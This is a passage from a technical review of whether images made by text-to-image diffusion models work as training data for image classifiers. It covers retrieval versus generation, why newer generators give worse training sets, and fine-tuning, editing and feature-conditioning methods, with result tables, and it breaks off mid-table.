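Burg et al. (2023), in *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation*, had already found the same order, by a much smaller margin. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a tenth of ImageNet, then doubled the training set in different ways. Accuracy was 57.2% with the original images alone. It rose to 60.1% with images generated from the prompt "A photo of" plus the class name, 61.2% with the best of several methods that adapted Stable Diffusion to ImageNet, and 62.6% with retrieved images. Doubling the set with more ImageNet photographs gave 70.2%, so neither generation nor retrieval was a good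 substitute for more images from the original dataset. Retrieval also took much less computation than generation, since it needed a search index and an internet connection, while generation took hundreds of GPU hours.

The advantage shrinks when real data are plentiful. According to Geng and colleagues' summary of this earlier work, generated images matched retrieved ones on the whole of ImageNet but did not beat them. The 14-point gap on aircraft is thus closer to a worst case than to a typical one, probably because the classes differ in fine details.

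### When retrieval is not an option

Retrieval requires access to the generator's training data, which is often unavailable. The data may belong to a company, contain private records or be too large to download. Geng and colleagues accept that generated images remain valuable in these cases because they provide knowledge that is otherwise inaccessible. The privacy argument is weaker, however, because generated images may reproduce some of the images that were meant to stay private. Sariyildiz and colleagues point to evidence that Stable Diffusion memorised at least part of its training set.

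Sometimes the training data are available but contain too few relevant images. Geng and colleagues searched two billion images and found only 139,000 usable images of aircraft, and there will be far fewer of rarer subjects. They cite a case in which generated images worked better. Zhou, Sahak and Ba (2023) adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images, and a classifier trained on its output outperformed one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. The comparison was unequal because the generator had additional real data, but a hospital would face the same choice.

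A generator can combine things that never appear together in its training data. If it has learned cows and beaches separately, it can draw a cow on a beach even when there is no such photograph to retrieve. Geng and colleagues recommend trying this next. The evidence so far is mixed. Tian and colleagues found that random pairings of objects and places, such as a blue whale on a football field, gave worse features than settings that a language model had identified as plausible. In the ImageNet-100 experiments of Sariyildiz and colleagues, random settings at the low guidance scale slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs but raised it from 14.9% to 21.9% on a collection of deliberately difficult ones. Unusual combinations may therefore be most useful when the test images are also unusual.

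Better generators might also close the gap. Geng and colleagues could test only Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, because no other modern text-to-image generator had public training data at the time, and retrieved images beat generated ones from all three. But newer versions do not necessarily produce better training images. When Hennicke and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion 1.4 with version 2.1 in their ImageNet-100 experiment, accuracy on real photographs fell from 64.8% to 40.3%.

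## Why newer image generators make worse training data

Stable Diffusion 2.1 could be an exception. To test whether newer generators in general make worse training images, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared thirteen open text-to-image models released from 2022 to 2025. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. They then trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each model's 100,000 images and tested it on 10,000 real photographs. The last column gives each classifier's accuracy on new images from its own generator.

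| Training images | Year | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
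| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2 | 77.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0 | 97.6 |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1 | 97.3 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1 | 94.4 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The abstract says that accuracy "consistently declines", which is a little too strong. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than all three models from 2023, and Lumina 2.0 did better than Flux-dev. Still, no later model came within six points of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the newest was the worst of all. (The paper's conclusion speaks of fourteen generators. Its sample pictures do include a fourteenth, labelled "pixelart", but the results table has no score for it.)

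The GenEval benchmark measures how well a generator follows prompts by checking whether its pictures show the right colours, positions and numbers of objects. Generators with higher GenEval scores tended to produce worse training images from class-name prompts. This held for a ResNet-50 and three other classifier designs.

Object detection and segmentation showed the same decline. SAM 3, a segmentation model, drew the boxes and masks on both the generated and the real images.

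| Training images | Detection (average precision) | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 11.0 | 40.2 |
| Flux-dev | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.1 | 12.6 |

(Another table in the paper lists an mIoU of 47.6 for the real images, but that number is their detection score at an IoU threshold of 0.5.) Both networks started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on real ImageNet photographs, but this did not prevent the poor results. The generated images were the same as in the classification test, so these results are better evidence of the range of tasks affected than of differences between the generators.

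### Shape, texture and fine detail

Adamkiewicz and colleagues looked for the fault by removing one kind of information from both the training and test images and checking whether the gap between real and generated training data shrank. A smaller gap would mean that the removed information was part of the problem.

They first separated shape from texture. To isolate shape, they used a depth-estimation model to turn every picture into a depth map, which keeps the outlines of objects but loses colour and textures such as fur and brickwork. They then trained a ResNet-50 to classify the depth maps. For texture they used BagNet, a classifier that processes patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot detect the shape of anything larger. The gap was narrower with depth maps than with ordinary pictures, and much wider with small patches. Generated shapes are therefore closer to real ones than generated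 textures are, which agrees with the work by Geng and colleagues on generator artefacts that Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite. The result also fits the painting experiment of Hennicke and colleagues, where a large gap remained after the texture was gone, so texture is one of several causes.

A similar test separated coarse from fine detail. Blurring a photograph keeps its low frequencies, which are the gradual changes in brightness and colour, and removes its high frequencies, such as hairs and sharp edges. Classifiers that saw only low frequencies had about the same gap as those that saw ordinary pictures, while classifiers that saw only high frequencies had a larger gap. The paper's text has the two filters the wrong way round, but presumably the low-pass filter kept frequencies up to 20% of the highest the image can hold, and the high-pass filter kept those above 80%.

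Some of the damage at high frequencies comes from the autoencoder and not from the diffusion model. The researchers passed real photographs through three autoencoders, with no generation in between, trained on the results and tested on unaltered photographs:

| Training photographs | Unfiltered | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
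| Through the autoencoder of SDXL | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Through the autoencoder of Flux | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

When images are filtered to keep only high frequencies, compression alone lowers the classifier's accuracy by 14 points. On unfiltered images the loss is only 2.4 to 3.3 points, about the same as Ravuri and Vinyals found for VQ-VAE-2, because the classifier can fall back on coarser information. The loss is also nearly the same for all three autoencoders, so compression can't explain why a classifier trained on Flux-dev images scored 26 points lower than one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images.

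Each generator also seems to leave its own patterns in its images. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 identified with 100% accuracy which of four recent generators had made an image, and a two-layer network reached 98.81%. A network that shallow probably relies on simple, local patterns. A classifier trained on the images could learn these patterns too, but the result doesn't show that they would harm it.

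### Density, coverage and recall

The other suspect is a lack of variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured it with density and coverage, which Naeem and colleagues introduced in 2020. Both start from features, the lists of numbers into which a network such as CLIP converts each picture, so that similar pictures lie close together. Around each of N real images, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Balls are small where real images are plentiful and large where they are rare. For M generated images,

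density = (number of times a generated image lies inside a ball) / (k × M)

coverage = (number of balls with at least one generated image inside) / N

An image inside three balls counts three times for density, which can therefore exceed 1. Coverage cannot.

Suppose that each picture has a single feature, that four real images lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and that k is 1. The nearest neighbours are 1, 1, 2 and 4 away, so the balls run from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 1 to 5 and 3 to 11. Three generators each make four images:

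| Generated images | Times inside a ball | Density | Balls reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 | 2.0 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 2.5, 6, 12 | 4 | 1.0 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The first generator repeats one very typical picture. The second makes one picture, at 12, that is unlike any real image, but its pictures cover all the real images. The third makes only pictures that are unlike the real images.

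In the experiment, accuracy on photographs rose as density fell and coverage rose. Many of the weak generators resembled the first row, with high density. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both measures, a milder form of the third row. The sample pictures illustrate this. Newer models tend to put the object in the middle of the frame, clearly visible, against a blurred or plain background, and SDXL tends to produce art when the prompt doesn't ask for a photograph.

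Coverage is a rather weak predictor of training value. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) generated 186 versions of ImageNet-100 with six families of generators, trained a ResNet-50 on each and compared its accuracy with about twenty measures of the images. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Within families, coverage correlated with accuracy at 0.63 using CLIP's features and 0.30 using those of DINOv3, another feature network. The correlations for recall were higher, at 0.86 and 0.87.

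Recall is instead the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn around the generated images. Four identical pictures have balls of zero size, so the first generator in the example has a recall of 0, though its coverage is 0.5. This probably makes recall better at detecting a collapse. But within the SDXL family, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.20, and the 186 sets are far from independent because they share prompts and starting noise.

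The same comparison offers little evidence that fine detail is the main cause. The share of high frequencies in a set was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.01). Two scores that predict how much people will like a picture had correlations of −0.46 and −0.55 with accuracy, so sets with prettier pictures were generally worse for training.

### Easy to recognise, poor to learn from

A classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures correctly classified 97.9% of new pictures from Qwen-Image but only 9.9% of photographs. The training had therefore worked, but what the classifier learned transferred poorly to photographs.

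In the reverse test, by contrast, Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs recognise generated images fairly well. Suppose a generator shows every labrador on grass and every golden retriever on autumn leaves. A classifier trained on these images can tell the breeds apart by the ground alone, and will then mistake a photographed labrador on leaves for a golden retriever. A classifier trained on photographs of both breeds on all kinds of ground had to learn how the dogs themselves differ, so it can classify the generated images easily.

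Wrong labels can't be the main problem. In a comparison by Bartkowiak and colleagues, a classifier trained on photographs recognised the intended class in 91% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures at the default guidance scale, but in only 60% without guidance. Yet a classifier trained on the unguided pictures reached 49.8% accuracy on photographs, against 30.0% for one trained on the guided pictures. One version of the abstract of *When Pretty Isn't Useful* attributes the problem to poor "label-image alignment" as well as low diversity. The conference version names poor coverage of the real data instead, which fits the evidence better.

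A theorem explains why a test on generated images cannot catch this failure. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) considers a task with two classes and divides the real images into those the generator could produce and those it never would. A sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on the first group and wrong on almost all of the second, yet get the same score as a good classifier on any number of generated images. The researchers built such a classifier for images from four recent generators, and it had an error rate of at most 0.5% on generated images and up to 99.25% on real ones.

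They had to construct that classifier on purpose. Among networks trained in the ordinary way, those that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on real ones. This is consistent with the Qwen-Image result, because Odunlami and colleagues compared network designs, whereas the 97.9% and 9.9% come from a comparison of generators. A generated test set may be good enough for choosing between two networks even if it is useless for choosing between two generators.

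Under the theory, training should also succeed when few real images are far from every generated one, as long as neither the true labels nor the classifier's outputs change abruptly between similar images. The additional error is then limited by the probability that a real image is that far away. Coverage and recall measure something similar to this probability.

### What detailed captions restore

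Newer generators produce much better training data when the prompt describes a whole scene. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model write two or three sentences about each real training photograph, covering the foreground, the background and all visible objects. The prompt was the class name followed by this description. Accuracy and coverage rose, and density fell. These changes were largest for the generators that had done worst with class names alone.

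The reason seems to be that some newer models produce little variety unless the prompt changes. With a class name as the prompt, 500 pictures of a koala differ only in their starting noise, which has little effect in these models. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) shows this for SDXL-Turbo and Flux-schnell, which give "surprisingly little visual variation" when sampled repeatedly with one prompt. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this from a generator that can no longer make whole kinds of picture. The model can still make varied images if it gets different prompts, and 500 captions provide 500 of them, each with its own setting, pose and camera angle.

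Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested this by replacing 500 captions per class with 100 and generating five images from each. The generators that had benefited from captions, such as Qwen-Image, Flux-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5, lost more from this change than those that do well with class names. Their images had been getting variety from the wording of the captions instead of from the random noise.

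Captions hardly improved the accuracy of the classifiers restricted to small patches or to high frequencies. A caption can specify a wet dog on a jetty seen from above, but not how its hairs lie. The generator and its decoder fill in that detail in much the same way for every prompt. Since captions raise accuracy so much while barely changing texture, most of the newer models' deficit with short prompts must come from lost variety.

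Bartkowiak and colleagues report results for several generators, again on ImageNet-100 with 500 images per class. FLUX.2-klein is a fast model from 2026, and "base" is the slower model it is based on. Training on real photographs gave 77.1% accuracy.

| Generator | Class names | Descriptions written without photographs | Captions of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance scale 2 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 57.3 |
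| Stable Diffusion 2.1, guidance scale 2 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 57.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 12.9 | – | 40.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 17.1 | 37.9 | 55.0 |
| FLUX.2-klein base, no guidance | 45.1 | 42.9 | 63.0 |

When the prompts are captions of real photographs, the order changes, and the 2026 base model beats Stable Diffusion 1.5 by almost six points. The decline therefore applies to short prompts, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues limit it to "simple captions" in their summary. But captions of real photographs are a best case, because they carry information from the real training set into the generated one, and anyone who has those photographs could train on them directly. The middle column gives results without real photographs, using descriptions that a language model wrote from the class name and random hints about scene and viewpoint. These descriptions more than doubled the score of FLUX.2-klein but did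 not improve the scores of the older models.

### Guidance and distillation

Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2 for all their generators. That sounds fair, but the same number doesn't have the same effect in every model. In Flux-dev it isn't even the same operation, since the model takes the guidance scale as an input and makes a single prediction instead of combining two. Bartkowiak and colleagues varied the scale, with class names as prompts:

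| Generator | Higher guidance scale | Accuracy | Best scale tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.5 | 32.9 | 2 | 52.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7.5 | 30.0 | none | 49.8 |
| SDXL | 5 | 28.6 | 2 | 32.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 3.5 | 21.1 | none | 44.9 |
| Flux-dev | 3.5 | 12.6 | 1 | 30.6 |
| FLUX.2-klein base | 4 | 23.6 | none | 45.1 |
| Z-Image | default | 17.6 | none | 45.6 |

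"None" means a scale of 1, at which the prediction made without the prompt drops out of the formula. A scale of 2 suits Stable Diffusion 1.5 well, but it leaves the FLUX.2-klein base at 34.8%, ten points below its best. The single setting therefore exaggerated the decline, but even at their best settings, none of the newer models in the table matches Stable Diffusion 1.5 with class-name prompts.

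Most of the harm from guidance happens early. In the FLUX.2-klein base, guidance in all 50 steps caused a drop of 21.4 points, and guidance in the first ten steps alone caused a drop of 17.5. Guidance only after step 20 caused no drop. The first steps determine the layout of a picture, so strong guidance at that stage probably pushes all pictures towards the same composition.

Distillation has a similar effect. It trains a fast "student" model to do in a few steps what its base model does in dozens. Three of the thirteen generators (the two Turbo models and Flux-schnell) are students, and they took three of the four lowest places. FLUX.2-klein, also a student, reached 17.1% accuracy, against 45.1% for its unguided base. When Bartkowiak and colleagues used the base model for the first two of the student's four predictions, accuracy rose to 39.9%. They then trained a small add-on for the student's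 first prediction, which raised accuracy to 43.8% without the base model. Modifying the student helped more than adding pictures. Going from 100 to 3,000 pictures per class raised the unmodified student's accuracy from 12.6% to 19.5%, below the 24.4% that the modified student reached with 100.

Restoring visible variety may not restore much training value either. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) describes a method that makes layouts and colours more diverse with little loss in prompt following. Bartkowiak and colleagues had to change the method's optimiser to make it work, and in their test it raised FLUX.2-klein's score from 17.1% to only 20.7%.

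Image size may also have put some newer models at a disadvantage, because several are designed for 1,024 pixels a side and Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran every model except SDXL at 512. The limited evidence suggests the effect is small. For one distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the larger size added 1.9 points.

*Fast and Useful* largely confirms that popular new generators, as people normally run them, are poor sources of training images, and it attributes much of the problem to settings and distillation. The two studies disagree on details. At the same guidance scale, Stable Diffusion 2.1 trails version 1.5 by 15 points in one and by less than three in the other, so any single row is weak evidence. Neither study ranks proprietary generators. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) tests one, Google's Nano Banana, but on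 medical images, so its place in an ImageNet ranking is unknown.

### Adding the images to real photographs

All the accuracies so far come from models trained only on synthetic images, so they don't show that adding such images to real ones does harm. The differences between generators become far smaller when the model also learns from real photographs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 2 raised accuracy by 19 points in synthetic-only training, but by only 0.6 points when Bartkowiak and colleagues added the same kinds of images to 500 real photographs per class.

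They ran the comparison with FLUX.2-klein too, and gave the real-only baseline the same number of training steps:

| Training images | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 500 real per class | 78.8 | 21.6 |
| The same plus 500 from FLUX.2-klein | 78.7 | 23.7 |
| The same plus 500 from the modified FLUX.2-klein | 80.4 | 31.8 |
| Full ImageNet, 1.28 million real | 76.7 | 24.4 |
| The same plus 1.28 million from FLUX.2-klein | 76.0 | 24.0 |
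| The same plus 1.28 million from the modified FLUX.2-klein | 76.5 | 27.7 |

On full ImageNet, adding generated pictures that gave only 8.4% accuracy on their own lowered accuracy by 0.7 points from the baseline, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.9. Part of this small drop may be due to the experiment's design. The number of training steps was fixed, so with 1.28 million generated pictures added, the network trained on each photograph half as often. Adding the modified generator's pictures lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.2 points and raised it on sketches by 3.3, although every prompt had asked for a photo.

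## Fitting the generator to the real dataset

A caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so researchers have looked for more direct ways to bring generated images closer to a dataset. There are three main ones, and many methods combine them:

| | Fine-tuning | Editing | Feature conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The real training set with its labels | One real photograph and a prompt | The features of one or two real photographs |
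| Steps | Continue the generator's training on the set, then generate as usual | Add noise to the photograph, then remove it under the prompt | Start from pure noise, with the features as an extra input |
| Output | New images that resemble the dataset | Variants of the photograph | New images with similar content |
| Typical failure | The generator memorises a small set or learns its classes wrongly | A near-copy, or an object of another class | Images that stay too close to the source photograph |

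### Fine-tuning Imagen on ImageNet

*Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues, 2023) is the landmark study of fine-tuning. The Google researchers continued training the company's text-to-image model, Imagen, on the ImageNet photographs, with class names as prompts. Imagen's first diffusion model generates an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. The researchers fine-tuned the first two models on 256 of Google's TPU chips and left the third unchanged. They also cut the first model's guidance scale from Imagen's usual 10 to 1.25.

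A ResNet-50 trained only on the resulting images reached 64.96% top-1 accuracy on real photographs with 256-pixel images and 69.24% with 1,024-pixel images, compared with 73.09% for the same network trained on real photographs. Naive transfer from Stable Diffusion had given 42.9% on the same 1,000 classes, though with a different training procedure. Azizi and colleagues leave open why the larger images worked better even though the classifier received both sizes shrunk to the same resolution. Imagen's pretraining on web images may have contributed less than expected, since images from an earlier diffusion model trained on ImageNet alone had already given 63.02% at 256 pixels.

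Azizi and colleagues then added 1.2 million generated images to the real training set. Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, of which these are a selection (ResNet-RS is a ResNet with a stronger training recipe, and DeiT is a transformer):

| Classifier | Real only | Real and generated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 78.17 | 1.78 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.59 | 80.15 | 1.56 |
| ResNet-RS-50 | 79.10 | 79.97 | 0.87 |
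| ResNet-RS-152 | 82.81 | 83.10 | 0.29 |
| DeiT-S | 78.97 | 80.49 | 1.52 |
| DeiT-L | 82.22 | 83.05 | 0.83 |

Within each family, the gain shrinks as the real-only baseline improves. For the strongest ResNet-RS it is only 0.29 points.

More generated images did not help further, except at very low resolution. These are the results for the ResNet-50:

| Generated images added | 256 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
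|---|---|---|
| None | 76.39 | 76.39 |
| 1.2 million | 77.61 | 78.12 |
| 2.4 million | 77.16 | 77.48 |
| 3.6 million | 76.52 | 76.75 |
| 4.8 million | 76.09 | 76.34 |
| 10.8 million | 75.04 | 73.70 |

At four times the size of the real set, the improvement has shrunk to 0.13 and 0.36 points, and at five times accuracy is below the baseline. Azizi and colleagues are therefore generous in calling the improvement significant up to four or five times the size. The 1,024-pixel images gave better results in small numbers but lowered accuracy more in large ones. With 64-by-64-pixel images, accuracy kept rising up to 10.8 million additions. The researchers suggest that small images contain less information, which leaves more for generated images to add, and that the decline at higher resolutions may reflect a bias in the generator.

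### Low-rank fine-tuning for small datasets

Few people have over a million photographs or 256 TPU chips. With a small dataset, adjusting all of a generator's parameters is expensive and makes it easy for the generator to memorise the photographs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts far fewer. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

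W′ = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. At a rank of 8, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so training changes only the 16,000 numbers in B and A.

Textual inversion is lighter still, because it leaves the network unchanged and adds a new word to its vocabulary. For example, Stable Diffusion contains little information about the sage thrasher, an American songbird, so the method adds a word for it. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent this word, until the prompt "a photo of a" plus the new word helps the generator remove noise from real photographs of the bird.

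*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven published methods, rebuilt in one codebase, on the same data. Textual inversion followed by LoRA took about 3.3 GPU hours per dataset, which makes it appealing to small research groups. *Using diffusion models for generating synthetic training data* (Ciarella, 2026) describes a brain-scan project that had only a handful of annotated images. The traditional substitute, a brain drawn mathematically from ellipses, produces the same picture every time, so the team fine-tuned a pretrained generator instead.

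The choice of generator can determine whether fitting it to the real dataset helps. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Stable Diffusion in the same way on five photographs of each of 200 bird species, then used them to edit those photographs. A classifier trained on the real photographs alone reached 52.2% accuracy. Using version 1.5 raised this to 60.4%, while versions 2.1 and 3.5 lowered it to 48.7% and 44.7%. The two newer versions produced sharper-looking birds but lost details of plumage and beak that identify the species. On Caltech-101, a collection of mostly everyday objects, accuracy with the three versions differed by less than half a percentage point. Tuning the recipe for each version might have narrowed the gap on birds, so the result is better evidence about reusing a recipe unchanged than about the generators' limits.

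Detailed captions also lowered accuracy when used in fine-tuning, although they help during generation. Li and colleagues found that adding a description of the setting and style to each fine-tuning prompt reduced accuracy on the birds from 60.4% to 54.9%, while using the descriptions only to generate images raised it to 61.2%. They suspect that long captions make it harder for the generator to learn the new concept.

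### Editing real photographs

Editing starts from a real photograph instead of pure noise. The program adds noise to the photograph, as in a diffusion model's training, and the generator removes it, guided by a prompt. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise is added. If a full generation takes 50 steps, at a strength of 0.3 the generator runs only the last 15. The photograph's layout survives because the skipped early steps are the ones that determine layout. At 0.9 the generator runs 45 steps, and little of the photograph remains except rough colours and shapes.

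Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models*, combined editing with textual inversion in a method they call DA-Fusion:

1. Learn a new word for each class from its few labelled photographs.
2. Make ten edits of each photograph under a prompt with that word, choosing the strength at random from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
3. Give each edit the label of its source photograph.
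4. Train the classifier on batches in which each image has an even chance of being real or generated.

The method was tested on everyday objects from the standard Pascal VOC and COCO datasets, with a few photographs per class. Accuracy rose by up to 10 points over a baseline that used only flips and rotations. Random strengths gave about 50% more improvement than a fixed strength of 0.5.

A generator trained on thousands of web images of trains could pass information from those images to the classifier, which would make the editing method look better than it is. In the tests with gains of up to 10 points, the prompts left out the class names. For a stricter test, Trabucco and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion's weights so that it could no longer generate the classes by name, which took two hours per class. The largest gain then fell to 5 points, so roughly half of the best result seems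 to have come from the generator's earlier training. The unmodified-generator method of He and colleagues, which uses class names and a fixed strength, did no better than the baseline in this test.

Trabucco and colleagues also built a dataset of drone photographs of leafy spurge, an invasive plant in North America. They searched Stable Diffusion's training data for similar pictures and found no aerial ones. The first picture of leafy spurge was a close-up, ranked 35th in the search results. DA-Fusion improved accuracy on this dataset too, so the method can help with subjects that the generator has hardly seen.

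### Keeping the label or adding variety

Lightly editing an image almost certainly preserves its label but gives the classifier little new to learn from, while stronger edits add variety at the risk of turning the object into something else. The best strength depends on how well the generator can depict the classes. ImageNet-100 has mostly familiar classes, and accuracy on it rose from 66.3% to 77.1% when Li and colleagues raised the strength from 0.1 to 0.9 with an unmodified generator.

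With bird species, strong edits by the unmodified generator produced the wrong bird or no bird at all, so Li and colleagues had to use a strength of 0.1. Those edits were nearly copies. By their measures of precision and recall, 99% of the edits resembled real images, but they covered only 5% of the real variety. Fine-tuning made a strength of 0.9 usable. The table gives accuracy with five photographs per class:

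| Method | Generator | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | – | 52.2 | 32.3 |
| Real Guidance | Unmodified | 52.8 | 32.9 |
| DA-Fusion | New words | 59.4 | 33.4 |
| Diff-Aug | New words and LoRA | 60.1 | 36.2 |
| Diff-Mix | New words and LoRA | 63.4 | 40.6 |

Diff-Mix edits a photograph of one class using the prompt for another, so that a new bird appears in the old bird's surroundings. This adds more variety than editing within a class, and it was the best method on both datasets. With only one photograph per aircraft type, however, fine-tuning could not teach the generator the types. DiffuseMix, which changes only the style of a photograph and keeps part of the original, did slightly better in that case (13.0% against 12.2%).

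The same method can help or harm depending on how finely the labels divide the world. Li and colleagues tested this on 9,721 photographs of animals, plants and fungi, which they labelled by species, by family and by order (a larger group, such as all beetles):

| Labels | Classes | Real only | Real Guidance | Diff-Aug | Diff-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 810 | 41.9 | 39.0 | 32.9 | 37.0 |
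| Family | 339 | 47.9 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 45.1 |
| Order | 123 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 54.6 | 55.4 |

All three methods lowered accuracy on species, Diff-Aug by nine points. An edit that turns one beetle into a related species makes the species label wrong but leaves the order label right, which probably explains most of the difference between the species and order results. Even at the order level, accuracy tended to fall for plants and rise for insects and fungi. Li and colleagues note that insects stand out from their background, whereas the flowers and leaves that identify a plant are often indistinct in photographs.

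Fine-tuning can be worse than using the generator unmodified. On microscope images of eight types of blood cell, with five real images per type, light edits by the unmodified generator raised accuracy from 60.0% to 70.7%, while Diff-Mix, which fine-tunes the generator, lowered it to 58.0%. The fine-tuned generator produced convincing cells but did not reproduce the subtle differences in nucleus and staining that distinguish the types.

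### Changing the background with ALIA

Some edits deliberately change the surroundings and leave the object alone. This is useful when the photographs met in use come from other places than the training photographs. Dunlap and colleagues designed ALIA (automated language-guided image augmentation) for this purpose in 2023. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the steps as its authors ran them for comparison:

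1. A captioning model describes example photographs from the conditions in which the classifier will work.
2. The language model GPT-4 condenses the captions into a short list of settings that do not mention any class.
3. The generator edits the training photographs under prompts based on these settings, at a strength of 0.3 or 0.5.

The examples in the first step give ALIA information about the test conditions that a real-only baseline lacks.

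*A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) summarises Dunlap and colleagues' results on three datasets. On iWildCam, which contains wildlife-camera photographs with a shift between training and test conditions, ALIA beat all the alternatives, including adding more real photographs. On Waterbirds, which artificially ties types of bird to types of background, ALIA raised class-balanced accuracy by 7% over other augmentation methods, but adding real photographs gave higher overall accuracy. Adding real photographs also gave the best results on an ordinary bird dataset with no shift, where ALIA came second. Generated images were thus most competitive when the problem was in the background, which a generator can change without needing much information about the animal.

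Prompts can also help when the test images differ in style from the training images. Li and colleagues trained on 20 photographs per class and tested on sketches. Accuracy rose from 2.3% without generated images to 24.9% with Diff-Mix, whose prompts named the target styles. On very simple line drawings it rose only from 0.8% to 5.0%, probably because the generator does not produce images in that style.

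ALIA gets no feedback about which images are hard for its classifier. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* reports better results from fewer images when the classifier's failures influence the prompts.

### Conditioning on features of real images

A generator can also receive a real photograph as a list of features. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation* (Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano, 2025) uses a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that accepts CLIP features together with a text prompt, without changing the generator's weights. Because the features of one photograph lead to images much like it, the method alters the features first. The best of the paper's nine variants takes two photographs of the same class, replaces part of one feature list with the corresponding part of the other, and sets about 40% of the numbers to zero.

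They tested the method on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 115,800 photographs, from 5 to 1,280 per class. They added generated images until every class had 1,280 images. Overall accuracy reached 59.6%, compared with 51.0% and 57.2% for two published methods that used no generated images. In classes with at most 20 photographs, accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 32.1% and 42.2% for those methods. Much of the overall gain did not require altered features, since an earlier study with a similar number of images had reached 57.9% from text prompts alone.

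The guidance scale again affected accuracy more than the new technique did. On a subset of 90 classes, altering the features raised accuracy from 63.0% to 66.9%, and lowering the guidance scale from 10 to 2 then raised it to 73.3%. But a scale of 10 was better on all four datasets where Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a pretrained classifier on a few photographs per class. They think clean pictures matter more than variety when there are few pictures.

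In these few-shot tests, their method beat DA-Fusion by up to 25 points. Their generator received the class names, but they took the DA-Fusion scores from Trabucco and colleagues, whose main experiments hid or erased those names. Some of the lead may therefore come from their generator's prior knowledge of the classes.

Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, went further and trained a new diffusion model on ImageNet-100 alone. During training, the model received each photograph's features from a pretrained feature network (the encoder). To generate new images, the researchers supplied the same features with different starting noise. They compared three encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, and also a generator that received only the class label. These are the scores of a ResNet-50 on real photographs:

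| Training images | Size of set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
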